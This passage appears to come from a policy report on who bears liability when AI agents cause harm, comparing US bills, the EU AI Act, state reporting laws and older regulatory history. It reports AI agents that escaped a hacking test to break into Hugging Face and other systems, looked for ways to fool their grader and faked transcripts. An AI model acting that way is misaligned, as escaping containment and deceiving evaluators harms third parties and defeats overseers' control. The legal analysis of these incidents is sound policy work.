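That figure makes the shift look bigger than it was. One participant put 10 per cent on the victim, 40 on the company, 35 on the user and 15 on the AI. Without the AI, the same participant put 12 per cent on the victim, 47 on the company and 41 on the user, so the three shares stayed in proportion. Another gave the same first answer but, without the AI, put 25 per cent on the victim, 30 on the company and 45 on the user, which lowered the company's share even though the AI belonged to it. The shares did not stay in proportion in 27 per cent of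 the answers that the researchers could test for this. In the wholesaler's case, raising the victim's share from 10 to 25 per cent would cut the award by $450,000.

The case about deleted data also suggests that people who keep poor backups could bear part of their own losses. The victim, a wholesaler, had ignored two emails recommending backups, and participants assigned him an average of 41 per cent of the fault. On a $3 million loss, that would cost him about $1.2 million, before accounting for the bankruptcy.

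Knowing the rules made little difference. Of 258 answers from participants who learned a rule with a threshold, 10 crossed it, as did 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One participant lowered the victim's share of fault from 50 to 49 per cent, just enough to preserve the award. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that states could make careless deployers and users of AI jointly and severally liable without much risk that jurors would invent fault to help a victim get paid.

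The evidence for that is thin. The estimates for each separate rule were too imprecise to exclude a modest effect, and real jurors hear lawyers and argue with one another. The experiment also treated the developer and the deployer as one company, so it does not show whether a jury would split the fault 60–40 between them. Its finding that people blame the AI matters more for California's section 1714.46, which stops a defendant from blaming the AI but does not require jurors to assign the AI's share of the fault to the company behind it.

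### Hacking, intent and harms that leave nobody liable

Suppose instead that the agent had broken into the wholesaler's system from outside. If a person had done this, the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, would let prosecutors bring charges and the wholesaler sue. But the law generally requires intentional access without permission, and a developer whose test agent escapes did not intend the break-in. The law also expressly rules out private suits over the negligent design of software.

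Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that today's law might hold nobody responsible when an agent does something for which a person could be prosecuted (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The defrauded customer is the clearest case for his view. Fraud requires an intent to deceive, which neither the developer nor the company running the sales agent had. Negligence law usually doesn't allow a claim for lost money alone. If a human salesman had told the same lies, the customer could have sued him and probably his employer. A company could therefore reduce its legal risk by replacing the salesman with software.

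Either Lior's employer rule or Ramakrishnan's wider duty of care would close this gap, but judges would have to adopt one of them first. Until then, Weil is right about many purely financial and emotional harms. His argument is weaker for physical injuries, where the victim can at least bring an ordinary negligence claim.

### Should developers pay however careful they were?

Strict liability would spare victims the hardest part of the proof, but Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose it under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. The existing rule for abnormally dangerous activities supports his prediction, because judges applying it consider how common an activity is and how much the community values it. Calo still expects negligence suits to push companies towards better testing and controls, as they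 have in computer security.

Georgetown professor Paul Ohm told September's Senate hearing that judge-made law was "flexible and adaptable enough" to handle new situations, Roll Call reported. But he still wants Congress to impose the strict liability that Calo thinks courts will not. The strongest reasons for strict liability are practical. The developer knows most about its model and can buy insurance or spread the cost of accidents through its prices. Under strict liability, it would also have to pay for harm that no plaintiff could trace to a particular careless decision, so it would have reason to look for precautions that a court would never have thought to require.

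The best argument against strict liability is that a developer can't charge for all the benefits its model provides. A model that finds software flaws helps the people who fix them and everyone whose computers become safer, but it can also help an attacker. If the developer has to pay for every attack while most of the benefit goes to others, it may withhold a model that does more good than harm. Ramakrishnan and Herbosch both make versions of this argument, which is more persuasive for misuse by criminals than for the wholesaler's case, where the agent damaged the business it was supposed to serve.

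Ramakrishnan thinks a more serious flaw of any kind of liability is that it discourages developers from investigating their models' dangers. He concludes that lawsuits can't replace regulation that has government bodies or neutral experts check, before any harm occurs, that developers look for risks and reduce them.

### The bills

Members of Congress have proposed three ways to change these rules, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has written a model bill:

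| Proposal | Stage | When the developer would be liable |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley | Introduced in September 2025 | It designed the system carelessly, failed to warn, broke an express promise about it, or supplied it in an unreasonably dangerous defective condition |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy | Announced in October 2026 | Its agent hacked someone, it lacked reasonable safeguards, and it knew or should have known the agent could hack |
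| CLAIM Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Discussion draft, October 2026 | Its agent caused harm, even if the developer took reasonable care |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Published in 2026 | A model at the frontier of AI caused harm covered by the bill, even if the developer took reasonable care |

Hawley and Murphy's bill would amend the hacking law. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) reported the bill's terms in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. An operator would face criminal and civil liability if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases against operators and developers, and Murphy said executives might go to prison. Holding a developer criminally liable because it "should have known" something is unusual, since most serious crimes require more than carelessness, and that part may be hard to pass.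 The bill would do little for the wholesaler, because the contractor's agent had permission to be in the wholesaler's system.

The CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct) would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). A third party like the wholesaler would no longer have to prove that the developer had been careless.

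The Future of Life Institute's model bill (2026) would let anyone hurt by a frontier model sue, alone or in a class action, for up to six years after discovering the injury. Developers could not force victims into private arbitration, rely on waivers or use contracts to make their customers cover the cost. Victims could still bring existing claims, such as negligence.

The AI LEAD Act would settle the question left open after *Garcia* by classing AI systems as products. It has no separate claim for manufacturing defects, as the lawyers' blog Drug & Device Law (2025) points out, so Herbosch's idea about training data would have to fit under a different claim. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a summary of the bill, sets out when a deployer would be liable. A contractor that merely used the agent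 would normally be dismissed from the case if the developer was solvent and before the court. A contractor that had substantially modified the agent, or deliberately misused it, could be jointly and severally liable with the developer. In either situation, the wholesaler could hope to collect its whole $3 million from the developer if it proved that the agent was defective. The wholesaler might not be able to sue at all, however, because the summary describes liability for harm to a "business or consumer" but lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals as possible plaintiffs.

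The Act would matter most if the developer were bankrupt. The contractor would then owe whatever the developer would have owed, even if the contractor had done nothing wrong. It could ask the developer for repayment, but the developer would have little to give. Businesses would therefore have a strong reason to check a developer's finances before using its agents, and small developers might find it harder to win customers.

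## Rules written in advance for AI

The bills in Congress described so far would mostly decide who pays after an AI agent does damage. Governments have also begun to tell AI companies what to do beforehand. The European Union has gone furthest, with its 2024 AI Act. Congress has passed nothing like it, so American developers face a mixture of presidential orders, export controls and state laws.

### The EU AI Act

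The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, set out its plans in a white paper in February 2020, according to Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*. It proposed the law itself in April 2021. That draft dealt with AI systems built for a particular purpose, such as ranking job applicants. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while the European Parliament and national governments were still negotiating. They added a chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of work and which other companies build into their own products. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages:

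| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on a few uses, such as social scoring |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| August 2027 | The same duties for models on sale before August 2025 |
| December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, originally due in August 2026 |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems inside regulated products, originally due in August 2027 |

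The Act places the heaviest duties on developers and deployers of high-risk systems. Some of these systems are safety components of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Others do sensitive work in fields the Act lists, including hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure. Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must assess and reduce its risks, check its training data, document how it works, make it keep logs, and design it so that people can oversee it. Deployers must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to watch the system, keep the logs, and stop using it if they have reason to think it has become dangerous.

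The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested each model and to give information to the companies that build on it. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also test them, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks they find. They must secure these models and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises them.

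A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, according to Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn’t Break the AI Act*. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or order it to take a model off the market.

### Why the high-risk duties are late

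A developer that follows official European technical standards can presume it has complied with the high-risk rules. But those standards were not ready, and many countries had not set up the bodies to check compliance. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives both delays as reasons compliance was costing companies more than expected. An unfinished technical specification had also delayed NHTSA's airbag rule in 1972.

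The amendment to the EU AI Act postponed the duties for stand-alone systems by sixteen months and those for systems inside products by a year. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those duties would have started, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It did not change the deadlines for general-purpose models. It also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or fake intimate images of real people, and gave the AI Office more power over AI systems that a developer builds on its own model.

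The high-risk duties will therefore begin more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. EU leaders signed the amendment on 8 July, three days before OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems, so it was too late to change it to cover agents that escape from tests.

### How far the duties reach agents

The Act has no category for AI agents. An agent counts as high-risk only if its purpose is on the Act's list or it is a safety component. The agent that deleted the food wholesaler's database in the earlier example was fixing a login fault, which is not on the list, so neither the contractor nor the developer would have had any high-risk duties. The developer would have had duties only for the underlying model, which it has to meet without knowing how a contractor will use it.

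Even where the high-risk rules do apply, they depend on a person being able to understand the system and step in. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a paper from a Microsoft-funded project at Queen Mary University of London, examine what happens when that is not so. The person using an agent chooses the goal, but the agent chooses how to reach it. Reed and colleagues argue that regulation generally rests on three assumptions that this undermines:

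- The regulated company can foresee the risks of its own activities and of the technology it buys.
- Human beings make the decisions and carry them out.
- The company can explain afterwards why something went wrong.

The most serious problem for the AI Act is that knowledge of the risks is divided. The model's developer knows about its weaknesses but not how customers will use it. The company that adapts it for an industry knows something about both, and the final user knows the job but may never have heard of the weaknesses. The combination may be dangerous even if each acts reasonably. Monitoring can also work against a company, because detailed records of an agent's behaviour may later prove that the company knew about the danger. Negligence law gives companies a similar reason not to monitor.

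Reed and colleagues think supervisors will need to see agents' logs while the agents are running, probably with the help of other AI systems. They suggest that until better measures exist, regulators should require an agent to do at least as well as a human would in the same situation. Britain's law on self-driving cars already uses a similar test. This standard is sensible for one agent doing one person's job, but it is hard to see who the human equivalent would be for hundreds of agents that attack a company together.

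Some regulators avoid the problem by judging results. When the Dutch tax authority's software wrongly marked thousands of benefit claimants as suspected fraudsters, the authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this, because an organisation that chooses to use such a system is responsible for what the system produces. California similarly bans the defence that an AI caused harm autonomously. Reed and colleagues point out that such strict duties soften in practice, because regulators rarely punish a company severely for one failure if it followed the regulators' guidance.

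The EU's rules on reporting accidents also fit single failures best. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticises the Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems because it covers a single failure by one agent but not harm that builds up as several systems interact.

### Europe's two liability laws

In September 2022 the European Commission also proposed rules for courts, in an AI Liability Directive that member states would have had to write into their own law. It would have let judges order a company to hand over evidence about a high-risk system, and in some cases presume that the company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

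A broader law, the revised Product Liability Directive, survived. It applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI. American courts have not settled whether software is a product. Under the directive, a victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. Judges can order the maker to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if one is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* treats both directives as responses to how hard it is for victims to get evidence about AI.

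The new directive would not help the wholesaler. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for destroyed data that they used for work. A woman whose AI assistant erased her family photographs might win, but a business that lost $3 million of records would have to rely on national law. The maker can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a country has removed that defence. Developers of unpredictable agents will probably use this defence often. The directive doesn't cover products that never reach the market, so it would not have applied to OpenAI's internal research model.

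### Voluntary access and export controls in Washington

In June 2026 an executive order from President Trump called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would let the US government examine their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it was not intended to create a licence. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis in October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, called the result a licensing system in practice.

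A company that expects the government to block its model seems to have little choice about joining a voluntary scheme. Export controls also let the government act extremely fast, partly because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and judicial review. An agency that wrote an ordinary rule for AI models would have to explain it and defend it in court. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, so other developers have no public standard to aim for.

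The framework also concerns models that a company is about to release, so it would not have covered the unreleased research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that the plan must cover risks from a company's internal use of its models, which the EU Act does not expressly mention. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger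 of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and it also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. The audits begin in 2028.

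A short deadline is little use if few incidents count. All three states define a critical safety incident in the same words, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. There are four kinds:

- the theft of a model, if it leads to death or injury
- a loss of control over a model, if it leads to death or injury
- a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage
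- a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

Governments would hear of a disaster on that scale without a report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that a California developer need only state when the incident happened, why the law covers it and whether the company was using the model internally, and briefly summarize it. The Office of Emergency Services can't demand a technical investigation. Large developers must also send the office quarterly summaries of their risk assessments for internal use, but they can send less if they do less assessment.

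The computing threshold is also quickly becoming outdated. LawAI, a research institute, predicted that more efficient training would soon produce models below 10^26 operations that outperform the best models at the time. This was already happening. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less computing than the threshold. LawAI proposes requiring any company that builds frontier models to report incidents involving all its general-purpose models, whatever their size.

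### Evaluators inside the companies

Illinois will not have its first audits until 2028, but some developers have already given outsiders access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, much the same access as employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom American bank regulators station inside large banks. It cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for an agreed area of work. These groups can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

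These arrangements are already producing criticism that the companies may not have wanted. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment about evidence that outsiders can't check.

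Evaluators inside AI companies have less power than bank examiners. Bank examiners work for an agency that can order a bank to change its practices, and the bank can't ask them to leave. An AI evaluator depends on a contract with the company, and the most it can do is write a critical report. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, asked Congress in September to make outside evaluators compulsory. Less than two months later, Apollo reached an agreement with OpenAI that gives it access to that company, but the agreement doesn't give anyone access to developers that refuse.

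### Bills for agent standards and tests

Members of Congress have proposed several kinds of advance rule for agents and the models behind them:

| Bill | What it would do | Who would have to comply |
|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act (Senator Mark Warner) | Create a Federal Trade Commission registry of trusted agents | Agents that act for consumers on large online platforms |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler) | Have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write security standards for agents within a year | Federal agencies, and probably contractors bidding for federal work |
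| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal) | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI | Developers of advanced AI |
| A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | Let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous model | Leading AI companies |

Warner's bill is largely about competition. According to a summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, *AI AGENT Act*, it would make big platforms give agents secure access so that start-ups could compete with the largest technology companies. In return, an agent would owe its user a duty of loyalty and could make little commercial use of the user's data. The bill would help someone whose shopping agent secretly favoured a retailer, but it would do much less for a company that someone else's agent attacked.

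The Stop Rogue AI Act focuses on security. Sabin (2026) reports in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* that NIST's standards would cover tamper-proof logs of what agents do, and that organisations would keep a continuous inventory of the agents they run. The logs would be useful evidence in a lawsuit like the wholesaler's. The inventory would have helped Hugging Face less, because the agents in its systems belonged to somebody else. Gottheimer wants companies to know who is behind an agent, which would also require a way to identify other people's agents. The standards would be voluntary for most companies, though a court might treat a breach of them as evidence of carelessness.

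The Hawley-Blumenthal bill comes closest to pre-approval. A developer that deployed an advanced system without taking part in the testing programme would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The Lieu-Moran bill would give the federal government a power similar to the one California's Department of Motor Vehicles used against Cruise, but only once the government knew about the danger. Sabin writes that other AI bills have made little progress in this Congress, and American officials urged the G20 countries in September to regulate AI lightly.

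### Which rules bound OpenAI in July 2026

OpenAI's hacking tests are a hard case for all these rules, because the company was not releasing a product when its agents escaped. The laws applied like this:

| Rules | Before the tests | After the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce the risks of GPT-5.6 Sol, but probably not those of the internal research model | Report a serious incident, on a generous reading |
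| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, including from internal use | Report only if the agents' deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe |
| New York and Illinois laws | Not yet in force | Not yet in force |
| June executive order | Nothing compulsory | Nothing compulsory |

The European Union's AI Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers therefore conclude the Act did not cover OpenAI's tests. The exemption does not extend to testing in the real world, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a test that was supposed to be contained. The legislators probably had planned real-world trials in mind, and OpenAI had planned to keep its agents off the internet.

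Pistillo argues for a wider scope, covering many AI systems that never go on sale, because a company can put a system into service by supplying it to its own staff for use in the EU. But he accepts that testing a system before using it internally is arguably exempt. If OpenAI was still only testing the research model, it might not be covered even under his reading.

LawAI also thinks GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack was enough to require a report on the whole incident, including the research model, because the Act covers incidents that a model causes "directly or indirectly". Sol went on public sale on 9 July, two days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This is a reasonable argument, but it depends on Sol happening to be on sale by then. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report.

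The incident also has to be serious. Legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for AI systems, and it covers deaths, major disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Lawyers usually take "property" to mean physical objects, and the incident at Hugging Face damaged none. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, and the Code of Practice gives companies five days to report them, but neither text is binding.

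OpenAI told the AI Office about Hugging Face anyway. The Commission later said the company had also reported its agents' takeover of a German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. But OpenAI had filed no formal report on the May incident at RubyGems, a Commission spokesman confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In that incident, agents flooded the Ruby software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

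In California, the outcome depends on whether the attack fits the fourth kind of incident. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, doubted that it met all the conditions, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The evidence of deception is stronger now, because METR found that agents had looked for ways to fool the grader and that some had faked their transcripts. The test measured hacking and was not designed to provoke deception. But OpenAI could still dispute that the attack showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, since it injured nobody and did limited damage.

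OpenAI announced its involvement the day after it found Hugging Face's credentials among its agents' files, so no reporting deadline would have made it go public sooner. Reporting laws matter more for incidents that a company would rather keep quiet. California's investigators learned of most of OpenAI's losses of control only because they asked.

The duties that applied before the tests were even weaker. SB 53 required OpenAI to follow a plan it had written itself. Under the Code of Practice, a company may continue developing a model only if the company itself judges the risks acceptable. When OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, no law required it to show anyone outside the company that the sandbox was secure.

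California may change its law. An executive order, N-9-26, directs state officials to recommend a new definition of a critical safety incident that covers losses of control like this one. LawAI proposes that developers report any autonomous cyberattack by a model, and any case where a model gets around its controls, whether or not it does harm. The proposal would also require reports of near misses and let the state compel records and testimony. For Europe, LawAI suggests protecting companies from sanctions when they report incidents, as aviation does. NASA's reporting scheme for pilots is a good precedent, but it excludes crimes and accidents. Protection for a company that had broken into someone else's computers would need similar limits.

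The AI Office has begun to use its new powers. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after agents from both companies hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and Constantin. Anthropic's model had entered three organisations without permission. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office thought them insufficient. California's attorney general made a similar complaint about OpenAI's answer to his subpoena. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. On security, the Office is asking whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

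## Speed, expertise, consistency and capture: what the cases show

In late 2026, the European Union is enforcing rules it wrote before any AI agent had escaped, while California is suing over agents that have escaped. The older technologies show how long each approach can take. The table measures the time from when a danger became public knowledge to the first mandatory safeguard for companies.

| Technology | What came first | Wait for a binding safeguard | What the other route added |
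|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | Lawsuits | 22 years to the weak 1838 Act, 36 to the 1852 Act | Pressure limits and salaried inspectors |
| Asbestos | Lawsuits, by two years | 41 years to the workplace limit | The limit itself and, in 2024, a ban |
| Cigarettes | Lawsuits | 34 years to the Master Settlement Agreement | FDA control over new products |
| Car design | Lawsuits | About 50 years to federal standards | Standards and recalls |
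| Airliners | An agency | Very little, since rules came with the first airlines | Compensation for victims' families |
| Nuclear reactors | An agency | None, since licensing came before the reactors | Compensation up to a cap |
| Cruise's driverless cars | An agency | 22 days | A private settlement with the victim |
| Tesla's Autopilot | An agency | About 7 years to the recall | A $243 million verdict, now under appeal |
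| AI agents in the United States | Lawsuits | Still waiting after four and a half months | Nothing yet |

Some of these dates are judgement calls. The dangers of driving were not discovered in a single year, so the row for cars runs from the *MacPherson* ruling in 1916 to the first federal standards in 1967.

Agencies mostly had the easier cases, which helps explain why they look much faster here. Early airlines asked Congress to regulate them, and the government owned nuclear technology before any private company could use it. Cigarette companies, by contrast, fought regulation for decades. An industry that resists regulation tends to get an agency late and face lawsuits in the meantime, which makes courts look slow.

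A better predictor of speed is whether an official already had the power to stop the company. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the death in Tempe. The FAA hesitated over the 737 MAX but still grounded it four and a half months after the first crash. Where Congress had to create the power first, people usually waited decades.

### Speed

Writing a federal rule takes years even when the agency has the power to write it. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. The GAO's 2012 study of 58 OSHA safety standards found an average of more than seven years.

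Lawsuits are not much quicker than rulemaking. A federal civil case that goes to trial typically takes about three years to get there, and an appeal can add another year or two. David Studdert and colleagues examined 1,452 closed medical malpractice claims in 2006 and found that they had closed an average of five years after the injury. A rule that takes four years to make also covers a whole industry, while a verdict binds only the company that was sued.

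In the historical cases, most of the delay came before anyone began writing a rule or won a significant suit. For four decades no federal agency was responsible for setting an asbestos limit, and OSHA had one in place the year after Congress created the agency. The first aviation rules took seven months, and the first car standards appeared a few months after the 1966 Act.

New agencies can move that fast when standards already exist for them to copy. OSHA took many of its first limits from existing industry and federal standards, and the first car standards drew heavily on the government's standards for vehicles it bought. The EU had no such standards for high-risk AI, which is one reason the duties for those systems are late. An American AI agency would have the same problem.

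*Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026) reprints an exchange between Senator Josh Hawley and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, from a Senate hearing in May 2023. Hawley suggested letting people sue AI companies instead of creating an agency, because agencies usually end up under the control of the companies they oversee. Marcus said that litigation could take a decade or more. Hawley asked whether he really thought litigation would be slower than Congress.

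The history of tobacco gives some support to both the case for courts and the case for agencies. Mississippi's suit against the cigarette companies led to a national settlement in four and a half years, while Congress took 13 years to give the FDA the authority over tobacco that the agency had claimed in 1996. But smokers had sued for forty years before Mississippi did and won nothing. Since the 2023 hearing, Congress has neither created a general right to sue AI companies nor set up a regulator for them.

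### What slow approval costs

Medicines are the best-studied products that need a regulator's approval before sale. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell company asked the FDA to approve thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer who reviewed it, thought the safety evidence was poor and kept sending the application back. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe limb defects in babies whose mothers had taken it. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, but only about 17 known cases were in the United States.

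Kelsey could not prevent all of those, because the law let Merrell test the drug without approval. The company had given tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors. In 1962 Congress tightened the rules on drug trials and began to require proof that a medicine works.

MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, see a similar gap in AI policy. They point out that the attacks of 2026 happened during research and testing, so rules that apply only at a model's release would have come too late. They overstate this a little, since one of the models in the Hugging Face attack had gone on sale two days earlier. But the drug law of 1960 did have the gap they describe, and Congress closed it.

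The 1962 law also reduced the number of new medicines. Sam Peltzman, the economist who later disputed the benefits of car standards, found that companies had introduced about 40 a year in the decade before it and about 16 a year afterwards. Some of that fall would have happened anyway. In 1978, Henry Grabowski and colleagues found that research productivity had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain, which had no equivalent law for most of that time.

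The delays could cause deaths. According to one widely quoted estimate, beta blockers, which European doctors were using to prevent second heart attacks, could save about 10,000 American lives a year. The FDA did not approve one for that purpose until 1981. But the estimate was for a drug called practolol, and by then its British maker had taken it off general sale because it damaged some patients' eyes. American caution had led to some deaths but had also protected people from harm.

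Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency works to deadlines. Typical review times fell from about two years to about one. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that extra harm from unsafe drugs had taken away at most about 56,000. That same year Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into serious safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed their data. Together, the studies suggest that hiring more reviewers can speed up approvals fairly safely but that deadlines alone may not, which is a reason for caution about the NRC's new 18-month limit for reactor licences.

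A regulator has reason to err towards delay, because the public can see the victims of a bad approval but seldom sees the victims of a late one. AI has both kinds of victim. Hugging Face's staff could not use leading commercial models to analyse the attack because the models' safety filters blocked the material.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for faster drug approvals and stricter AI regulation. He says a drug candidate usually takes seven to eight years to get through the regulators. For the most capable AI models, he wants compulsory testing and a government power to block release. He says he did not call for this in 2023 and 2024 because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and early rules might have missed the real ones.

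### Expertise

Agencies employ specialists, while courts have to bring them in from outside, but in these cases the agencies' specialists often lacked the facts. The FAA had engineers who could have judged the 737 MAX's software, but Boeing sent them an assessment of the wrong version. NHTSA's staff had crash reports on the Chevrolet Cobalt but did not know that turning the ignition switch off would disable the airbags.

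Discovery in lawsuits has brought out internal company records, including the Simpson letters, the 30 million pages in Minnesota and the evidence that GM had quietly changed its switch. Agencies can demand documents too, but they usually have to know what to ask for, and they have to watch many companies, while a plaintiff's lawyer can concentrate on one and may win a large payment.

Jurors are better at using evidence than their critics suppose. In the 1950s Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges how they would have decided about 4,000 civil cases that juries had heard. Judge and jury agreed on who should win in 78 per cent of them, and juries favoured plaintiffs only slightly more often than judges did. But judges may share jurors' mistakes. Studdert's team used a tougher test, having doctors review each malpractice claim for medical error. About three-quarters of the claims ended as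 the reviewers would have wanted, with payment where there had been an error and none where there had not. For every dollar that patients received, 54 cents went to lawyers, experts and courts.

Courts do worst when the science is disputed and the plaintiffs are sympathetic. More than a thousand families claimed that Bendectin, Merrell's medicine for morning sickness, had caused birth defects. The FDA thought it safe, dozens of studies found no link, and Merrell won almost every case, but it stopped selling the drug in 1983 because of the cost of defending the lawsuits. American women had no approved replacement for thirty years. In one of these suits, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to check that an expert's methods are reliable before a jury hears the testimony.

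That check helps only if independent experts exist. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that many leading AI researchers have close professional and social ties to the companies a plaintiff would be suing. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, argues more broadly that judges and state governments lack the technical knowledge to apply liability to AI consistently. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) replies that he underrates the limits of federal regulation. The older cases support LawAI on one point, since federal regulators with plenty of technical staff missed the faults in both the ignition switch and the 737 MAX's software.

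### Loper Bright and the end of deference

Judges also have the last word on what an agency may do. In 1984 the Supreme Court told them to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a practice known as *Chevron* deference. Six justices ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case about whether the government could make herring boats pay for the official observers they had to carry. The statute did not clearly settle the question.

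Chief Justice John Roberts held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. They may consider the agency's view, and they should still respect its findings of fact and any choices that Congress has plainly left to it. Justice Elena Kagan dissented. At the hearing, she had used a future AI law as an example, arguing that Congress would leave gaps in it because it could not foresee how the technology would develop. She doubted that judges were the right people to fill those gaps.

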